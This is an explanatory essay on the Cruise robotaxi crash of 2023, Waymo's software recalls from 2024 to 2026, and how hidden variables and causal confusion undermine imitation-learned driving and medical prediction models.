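The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds, during which the software's tracking of her became unreliable. The robotaxi eventually braked in response to an unidentified object in the road ahead.

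### How a side impact led to a pullover

After detecting contact, the software estimated the severity of the collision and chose a stopping manoeuvre. It considered what kind of object the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and other variables that Cruise redacted. Anything that was not a motor vehicle or another large object counted as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles, even if the software could not identify it. Unlike Uber's treatment of unknown objects in Tempe, this precaution worked. Exponent concluded that, because of it, the intermittent labelling made no difference to what the car did after the impact.

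The software got the location of the impact wrong. It took the location from its tracking data just before contact, and that data depended on lidar. By then the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, a problem called self-occlusion. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, was still in view. The tracking data did not reflect her actual position, and the software concluded she was at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

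For a frontal impact with a vulnerable road user, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, it performed an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road, out of traffic. The distinction has some logic, since a person hit by the side of a car is more likely to be beside it than beneath it. But the rule depends on the car correctly identifying where the impact occurred. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman describes the problem as functional insufficiency, meaning that a system works as designed but is inadequate for the situation.

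Even a real side impact would not have required the car to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either one would probably have kept the car still. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable, so a system has to remain safe when they occur.

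### Why a minimal risk condition depends on what has happened

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is supposed to reach after a failure or crash. Koopman points out that the engineering document SAE J3016 defines this condition as a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which, despite its name, need not be the least risky state available. The definition is aimed mainly at a vehicle that can no longer drive itself properly. If nobody is close by, the edge of the road is usually better for such a vehicle than a traffic lane, but if someone is under the car, it is better to stay in the lane.

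Suppose that dragging a person does 300 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a few minutes (the figure is invented). Moving the car reduces the expected harm only if the chance that someone is underneath is less than 1 in 300. Such a low estimate is unjustified when the car has just hit what its software treats as a vulnerable road user and has then lost track of that person. A rule based on the side of the impact doesn't use this probability.

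Waiting also leaves the choice open, since a stationary car can still pull over a minute later. Good's theorem supports looking under the car first, because doing so would have taken little extra effort. The car had already stopped, and remote staff were about to connect to its cameras.

Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. This rule would leave more robotaxis standing in traffic, so it would have to withstand the kind of criticism that Cruise had already drawn when its cars blocked streets and emergency crews. Koopman conjectures that such criticism could have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly.

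### Where the missing facts were

The lidar could not detect the woman's position in front of the bumper, so better processing of its data could not have recovered it. Cruise would have needed a sensor that covered the area close to and beneath the car, or a rule that treated this area as possibly occupied after a collision.

The wide-angle camera on the left side, however, captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car therefore had the measurement, but its software did not interpret it adequately.

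The software had also detected a pedestrian just ahead and to the left moments earlier. Koopman calls the car's behaviour consistent with "forgetting" her. Cruise's tracking seems to have failed because she was tumbling and partly hidden, whereas Uber's software discarded earlier tracking data by design, but the practical result was similar. A pedestrian who disappears from the tracking data a few feet away is almost certainly still nearby. Keeping her last known position, with growing uncertainty around it, would have given the software evidence that she might not be beside the car.

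The map error was a different problem because the software had a record of the lane edge, but the record was wrong. A system that relies on its map has no sign that anything is missing. The software might have been able to check the map against the street, where a bike lane marked off by flexible posts ran along the car's right side.

The car eventually stopped because its software detected a mismatch in how the wheels were turning. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control system responded to the resistance of the woman's body. Two seconds later, the accumulated difference between the left rear wheel's rotation and that of the others put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for a condition in which the software has registered a malfunction. The car then stopped, without recognising that someone was underneath. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but it took 3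 seconds, which Koopman notes fits the gradual slowing that Cruise's documents describe for one of its degraded states. Without the degraded state, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, the distance over which, according to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars could search for a place to pull over.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

In a public statement, Cruise said that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, allowing for the delay in the brakes. Koopman concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time.

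His conclusion is correct, but 0.78 seconds before impact was also when she landed in the lane. A car that waited for her to get there would have had no time to detect her and decide. The argument that the crash was avoidable is much stronger for a car that reacts to the Nissan's collision, 2.1 seconds earlier.

Exponent's figures allow a rough estimate of how hard that car would have had to brake (the author's estimate, not Exponent's). When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph (7.87 m/s) and was about 23.4 m from the point where it later struck her. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of

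$$\frac{7.87^2}{2(23.4)} \approx 1.3\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is gentle braking. If the software had taken a full second to respond, about 2 m/s² would have been enough, roughly what a driver uses for an ordinary red light. The estimate assumes that she would have landed in the same place. Unless the redacted passages contain a reason to think otherwise, it is hard to see why reacting to the Nissan's collision would not have helped.

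Koopman argues that the outcome of a collision in the next lane is inherently unpredictable, and that this is itself a reason to slow down. The software therefore did not need to predict where the pedestrian would land. Extra braking can cause problems, as Uber's false alarms showed, but cars hit pedestrians in the next lane so rarely that slowing every time would cause few.

Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which adds up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But Exponent overlooks that a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. By Exponent's 0.78-second deadline, a driver who started braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time. Only the fastest drivers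 in the range would have done so, and the conclusion still holds for most drivers who reacted to that impact. Koopman objects to the comparison itself. The industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so showing that a person would also have failed does not excuse the car.

He also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. He considers this a possible breach of California's vehicle code, which tells drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. A breach is not certain, because the code allows other action instead of slowing down. But the acceleration relied entirely on a prediction that she would stay out of the lane once she had left it, and it reduced the time to react if she came back.

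### Why remote staff could not intervene in time

Cruise contractors in Arizona could see and hear through a car's cameras and microphones after an incident, but they did not supervise each car continuously. They connected to this car within about 5 seconds of the impact, and it had already moved off after 1.83 seconds. Notes from an internal Cruise interview record that one operator saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this with the operators; one declined an interview and another did not reply.

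The car kept moving until 8.8 seconds after the impact, so the operators, who had just joined an unfamiliar scene, may have had only about 4 seconds to understand a slightly delayed picture and act. They had no earlier chance to intervene because the software did not need anyone's approval to move. Koopman argues that it should have needed approval after such a collision. He adds that a safety driver in the car could have been expected to notice and stop the dragging. A safety driver may miss a hazard ahead, as Uber's operator in Tempe did, but running over someone is much harder to miss.

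Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services. A bystander called them within about two minutes. The car had already been standing still for several minutes when emergency responders told the remote staff to keep it where it was.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless cars. Cruise told NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, that after some collisions, such as one with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the car might pull over when it should stay still. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. As with Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, this is a company's own claim about a case it already knew. The recall concerned only what the car did after a collision, so it did not address the car's failure to account for the possibility that the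 Nissan would hit the woman.

Cruise could have taken its cars off the road sooner. The day after the crash, its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles.

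How rare the event seems depends on how it is described. Drivers seldom throw pedestrians into the path of a robotaxi, but the defect could cause harm after any collision with someone low on the ground in front of the car, including someone who had tripped. The recall used this broader description. Vogt's description fitted the crash more closely but was the wrong one for estimating how often the software might fail in the same way.

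### How Cruise's incomplete account affected regulators

The contractors in Arizona had seen the car moving, but Cruise's crisis team did not learn this that evening. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By the end of a 6 am meeting, more than 100 employees could have known this. But Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

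That day, Cruise employees briefed the NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed Cruise's driverless cars. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer questions about it, but they did not mention the dragging themselves. Connection problems interrupted the video in both meetings. The NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency also left out the dragging. DMV officials say the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remember showing the whole video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

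Showing the video clearly would probably have been enough to raise the issue. When Cruise played it without interruption to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, they noticed the car's second movement, had the video replayed several times and asked whether the woman was under the car. A regulator who didn't see that part could reasonably conclude that a hit-and-run driver had caused the crash and that the robotaxi had braked as well as it could.

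Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm relied mainly on documents and Cruise employees' recollections, and did not interview the regulators. Its report also includes second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that they had been lucky nobody asked about the car's movement.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. It cited both the car's behaviour and the omission of the pullover, which had hindered its assessment of whether the cars were safe. Cruise's driverless cars had remained in service in California during those weeks.

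## Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026: road situations the software misread

Cruise's recall followed a single crash, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, went through at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Its record therefore shows how well a company can supply missing facts once its cars are on the road. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA. When the defect is in software, the recall is usually an over-the-air update, and Waymo had often finished the update before it filed the report. The explanations in these filings are Waymo's own.

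### Two collisions with one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was injured. Waymo attributed both collisions to its software wrongly predicting how the pickup would move.

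A vehicle's orientation normally predicts its motion very well. Wheels roll in the direction they point and resist sliding sideways, so a car travels along its length, apart from the curve that steering adds. Software can therefore estimate where a car is heading before detecting any movement. Trailers are similarly predictable because they swing into line behind whatever is pulling them.

The pickup was an exception to both regularities. It was travelling backwards, so its steerable front wheels were at the rear, and they were turned to one side. A vehicle towed like this swings round until the wheels on the road point in the direction of travel, and stays at that angle. If the wheels were turned 20° from the body and were 3.5 m behind the hitch (both figures are invented), the body would settle 20° off the tow truck's line, with its trailing end 3.5 × sin 20° ≈ 1.2 m to the side.

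At 10 m/s, a vehicle moving along its own length at that angle would shift 3.4 m sideways in one second, about the width of a lane. The pickup would have shifted left, out of the Waymo car's lane. Under the trailer rule, it would also have moved left, into line behind the tow truck. Instead, it kept blocking the lane. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted, but either rule would explain why a car kept driving towards an object in its way.

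The car could hardly have seen which way the pickup's wheels pointed, but it didn't need that to predict the pickup's path. In a statement quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. If the mismatch persisted, the pickup's recent positions showed where it was going. As with Herzberg in Tempe, extending a line through those positions would have predicted the path better than a generalisation about how such objects move. It isn't public whether Waymo's software used the pickup's recent positions.

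Waymo described the configuration as exceptionally rare, which is plausible given the more than 10 million driverless miles that Waymo (2024) reported by the time of the recall. But a second collision was no longer improbable after the first, because the pickup was still on the road and the next Waymo car to come up behind it had the same weakness. Waymo began updating its software nine days later and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024.

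### Utility poles, gates and chains

Two further recalls concerned stationary objects. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a crash: the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard road edge in front of it, the pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Waymo corrected both the software and the map in 672 cars, so that either could make up for an error in the other. The other recall covered 1,212 cars and concerned collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) counts seven collisions that the agency had identified and nine more that Waymo reported, between December 2022 and December 2024, all without injuries. Waymo attributes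 them to how the software detected barriers and how it responded to them, but doesn't say how many collisions each explains. It claims only that its update made such collisions much less likely.

### School buses in autumn 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active.

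These cars had the information that the bus was loading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were already yielding to the bus when another part of the software took over. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, its software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should therefore move.

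This inference is sensible for most priority vehicles. A driver with an ambulance waiting behind them, for example, should clear the way. But a bus with its stop arm extended is staying where it is, so a car waiting for it isn't holding it up. The software used the signals when it decided to stop, then overrode the stop based on a conclusion that conflicted with them.

An earlier update, the release of 20 August 2025, had introduced the error. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. It changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions triggered the older rule about priority vehicles when the car was beside a school bus. The rule had not caused this behaviour before. Someone reviewing only the rule, or only the accuracy of the new predictions, could easily have missed the problem.

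Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and of no collisions.

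### A wrong answer from remote staff

The update did not end the violations. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

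In this case a human agent gave the car false information. The November repair did not help because it only determined what the car should do once it had accepted that a bus's signals were active. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent gave that answer.

Asking was a reasonable safeguard, but the value of an answer depends on how often the person answering is wrong. Suppose that the car's own sensors made it 90% likely that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 20 (both figures are invented). After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

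$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

A 32% chance of passing a bus that is loading children is far too high when the alternative is a short wait. The calculation also assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the car's. If a poor camera angle causes both to make errors, the agent's answer is even weaker evidence. The car could instead treat "No" as a reason to check again, and move only once its own sensors no longer detected an extended arm.

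### Did the school-bus update work?

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, which weakens the evidence against it.

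The violations in 2026 are better evidence. The NTSB lists one on 14 January as well as the one on 12 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin bus* reports one on 25 March. Koopman had already judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 cars, which is an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the update complete.

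Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not eliminate the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas NHTSA's query came almost a year after the update, a period that included roughly nine months of school. Even if the update had cut the monthly rate by three quarters, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after it.

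Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. At the pace of autumn 2025, when it received 12 in about seven weeks, it would have received around 30 in the school months since then (the author's estimate). Violations that nobody records or reports don't lead to citations, but a drop that large probably reflects a real improvement. The drop came after further changes, so it can't be attributed to the November 2025 update alone.

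### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Four recalls in 2026 concerned other situations. In April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down is often a good response to uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time to assess the hazard, but it is a poor one if the car reaches the water without finding out how deep it is. The same day, Waymo began keeping its 3,791 cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it worked on a permanent repair.

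Freeway closures were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The road works had been planned, so the missing fact was available before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make its cars aware of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had updated all the affected cars to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when possibly in one.

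*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that closed-lane incidents happened again in autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A rolling roadblock has no cones or ramp signs, so a car able to handle the April and May closures could still misread it. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

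The recall over hand signals, filed at the same time, did involve a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a car that followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, adds from the filing that on 8 May 2026 the car stopped as directed, passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, and it moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

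An order to stop remains in force until the officer cancels it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer. If the account is accurate, Waymo's software treated the order as over once it stopped detecting the signal, much as Cruise's car drove on after its software lost track of the woman.

### How Waymo corrects its cars, and how long it takes

Waymo learns of an incident through its own monitoring, a citation, a news report or a regulator. An internal Field Safety Committee oversees the analysis, and engineers then change a rule, a model or a map. They validate the change and release it to the fleet, often in stages. A separate Safety Board decides whether to file a recall. Waymo doesn't describe the validation in its filings. Developers commonly test such changes in simulation by replaying the recorded encounter with variations, as Volvo did with Herzberg's walk.

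| Situation | First incident in the record | Fleet fully updated | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 |
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |
| Officer's hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 |

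The main strength of this process is that every car receives the correction. After Waymo cars hit the pickup, all 444 affected robotaxis had new software within about a month, whereas human drivers in Phoenix learned nothing from the collisions.

But one of the cars has to encounter the situation first. In these recalls the first encounter did little damage, partly by luck. The same misjudgment can send a car into a closed lane that is empty or one where a road crew is working. Simulation helps only with the variations somebody thinks to include, and an engineer working on cones might not think of a rolling roadblock. Updates can also introduce errors, as the August 2025 release did, and they spread errors through the fleet the same way they spread repairs.

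When engineers don't yet know which fact the software lacks, Waymo's more dependable response has been to narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Keeping cars off freeways prevents every kind of freeway error, including those nobody has discovered, but it also means giving up freeway trips.

### A low crash rate alongside repeated errors

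Waymo says its cars are much safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's figures: 80% fewer crashes that cause injury, 91% fewer that cause serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the rate of pedestrian injury crashes is one twelfth of the human rate, which is also a reduction of about 92%.

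Waymo is making these claims about its own product, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark. A fleet that drives mainly in certain cities should be compared with people driving on the same streets. The figure for serious injuries is also less precise because those crashes are rarer. If human drivers would have had 20 such crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had 2, the estimated reduction would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 99%, even if the benchmark were known exactly. The advantage would still be large at the lower end, and nothing in the recalls refutes the claimed advantage.

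Most of the recalled behaviour could not have affected these injury rates, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus violations or the closed-lane events. A car that illegally passes a school bus while children are boarding changes the rate only if it injures someone.

An average can also hide a weakness that does cause injuries. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a given distance, one of them beside a school bus, and that robotaxis have 20 over the same distance, three of them beside a school bus. The robotaxis then have 80% fewer injury crashes overall but three times as many beside school buses. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi would care mostly about the overall figure, while a school district would care about the crashes beside school buses.

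Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The comparison is relevant, but human drivers break this rule for many different reasons, and no single fix would stop them all. When a fleet shares its software, one wrong inference can recur wherever the same situation does, so a run of similar violations is a strong sign of a defect that the company can find and remove.

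Until then, the company can keep its cars away from the situation. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children are commonly picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. A pause during those hours would have prevented the January violation even if no one had foreseen that a remote agent would give the wrong answer.

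## Learning from drivers and doctors whose reasons were not recorded

Engineers wrote the rule that sent Waymo's cars past loading school buses, so they could find it and change its priority. Developers can also train a model on recordings of people at work. For driving, the model receives what the car's sensors recorded at each moment and learns to output what the human driver did. This is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary labelled examples. The recordings contain the driver's actions but not the reasons for them. If the driver braked because of something the sensors missed, the model learns from the braking without any data on its cause.

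### Hidden variables and confounding

A hidden variable affects the outcome but is missing from the data. It is especially harmful when it also influenced the people whose actions the data record. A driving example can be drawn as a diagram with three nodes: what the car ahead is about to do, what the driver does, and whether there is a collision. One arrow runs from the car ahead to the driver, who responds to its brake lights. Another runs from the car ahead to the collision, because a car that slows suddenly is easier to hit. The third runs from the driver's action to the collision.

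The car ahead is a common cause of the braking and the danger. Statisticians call this confounding, and the car a confounder. If the log omits the car, braking and danger appear together with no visible reason, and an analyst who compared moments with and without braking might conclude that braking causes near misses.

In an invented example, the car ahead is about to brake in 10% of moments. The human driver sees its brake lights and brakes in exactly those moments. The model's only input is the speed of the driver's own car, which is unrelated to what the car ahead does. In the log, the driver therefore brakes 10% of the time at every speed.

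If the model always chooses the most likely action, it never brakes, even in dangerous moments, yet its actions match the human's 90% of the time. If it instead brakes at random at the rate it learned from the human, it brakes in one dangerous moment in ten and brakes needlessly in 9% of all moments. Its actions then match the human's only 82% of the time.

Adding a column for the brake lights to the log would make the copy perfect. The log also omits how much harm each mistake does. With the harms assumed earlier for the object beside the lane (300 for a collision and 1 for needless braking), never braking causes an average harm of 30 per moment, and braking at random causes about 27. Always braking would cause only 0.9, but a model that only copies the human cannot learn this.

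### When copying can succeed

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a model can match a person without having all of the person's information. Their motivating example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic, which capture the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the human driver always earns the full reward of 1. A model that copies how often the driver takes each action at each recorded speed and position earns 0.5 on average. The equations for this version imply that no other rule based on those inputs would do better.

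Copying is safe if the model receives everything that directly influenced the person's action and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. The more general condition is weaker. Draw the causal diagram and delete the arrows that leave the action $X$. Copying is guaranteed to reproduce the person's results if and only if the model's inputs contain a set $Z$ (possibly empty) that separates the action from the outcome $Y$ in what remains, written

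$$Y \perp X \mid Z.$$

In other words, among cases with the same $Z$, the person's choice must carry no information about the outcome apart from the effect of the choice itself. The braking example fails this condition because, at any given speed, the human's braking reveals that the car ahead is about to slow. The condition would hold if the hidden influence affected only the driver. For example, someone might drive a little faster when a favourite song comes on. The model doesn't receive information about the song, but if the song has no other effect on safety, a model that varies its speed at random in the same proportions gets the same results.

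The condition also shows that an extra input can do harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a motorway scene in which the model could also observe whether a car on the left was braking. That car's driver responded to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affected the outcome. The human driver whom the model was copying responded to the tail light but not to the weather. A model that used the left-hand car as a clue to the tail light therefore began responding to the weather too. Its distribution of rewards differed from the human's by 0.2937 on a standard measure of distance, compared with 0.0018 for a model that ignored the left-hand car.

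When the condition fails, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success, but the diagram and the recorded probabilities together sometimes can. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for an observed quantity carrying all of the action's influence on the outcome, and then for a policy that reproduces that quantity's distribution. Both methods depend on someone drawing the diagram correctly. If that person doesn't know that drivers watch tail lights, they will leave out the arrows that represent this, and the condition will hold in their diagram even though the copy fails.

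### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one method learned that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The model's inputs covered medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care that followed.

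In this diagram, the hidden variable is intensive care, which is a step between asthma and survival rather than a common cause of both. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to intensive care, which improves survival. The model learned the sum of these two effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die without intensive care and 5% with it, compared with 11% of other patients. The death rates in the data would be 5% for asthma patients and 11% for the others, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would choose the asthma patients and expose them to the 20% risk.

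The prediction stays correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients intensively. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that such a model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, while the project was meant to change who received that care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers never used them on patients. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers still chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight. They could have corrected the networks for asthma as well, but they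 worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women, who might also receive especially aggressive treatment.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each part. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, which the original project had not noticed.

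Readable models make such patterns easier to find, but fixing them still requires medical knowledge. Deleting the asthma curve makes asthma neutral in the model, which still understates the risk. A doctor can redraw the curve to raise the risk, but the data do not show by how much. Removing the asthma column and retraining is not obviously safe either, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features and could partly substitute for it.

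### Causal confusion: more input, worse driving

A model can also go wrong when its data include the true cause of a person's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The model with the masked dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians, but the model with the full images learns to brake when the light is on. This error, called causal confusion, occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

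The light predicts braking very well because braking lasts for more than one video frame. Suppose that a recording has 10,000 frames, that the human brakes in 20 periods of 50 frames each, and that the light in each frame shows whether the human was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each period and the first frame after it, so it makes 40 errors and matches the human in 99.6% of frames. But once the model drives the car, the light comes on only if the model has already braked, so if the light is off at the start, the model never brakes.

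*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) connects this to confounding by treating the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and activates the dashboard light. But this case differs from the missing brake lights because the camera can record the pedestrian, so a model trained on the right examples could learn to use that information.

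The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simple control tasks and video games. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave one the expert's previous action as an additional input. In the video games, they printed this action on the screen as a number. Both models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When the models chose the actions in the tasks and games themselves, the one with the additional input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong, it had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward.

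In a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, giving a model the car's past positions improved its predictions on held-out data but made it drive worse. It covered only about 54% of the distance that a model without that history did, and averaged 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision figures varied a lot between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the distance. The experiment doesn't prove that the model drove worse because it copied past actions, although that explanation fits the combination of better predictions and worse driving.

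These results are consistent with Good's theorem, which states that a free observation never lowers expected utility. The theorem applies only when the agent's probabilities are right for the situation in which it acts, and the link between the light and braking that held while a human was driving did not hold after the model took over. The results also do not support discarding other road users' earlier positions, as Uber's software did in Tempe. A car's own past positions are different because they also reveal what its driver was already doing.

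### Giving the model and the expert the same information

The most direct remedy for a hidden variable is to record it. A camera in the car can capture tail lights that a drone misses. Recording the treatment of pneumonia patients would help less, because if nearly every asthma patient went to intensive care, there would be few asthma patients treated elsewhere to compare them with.

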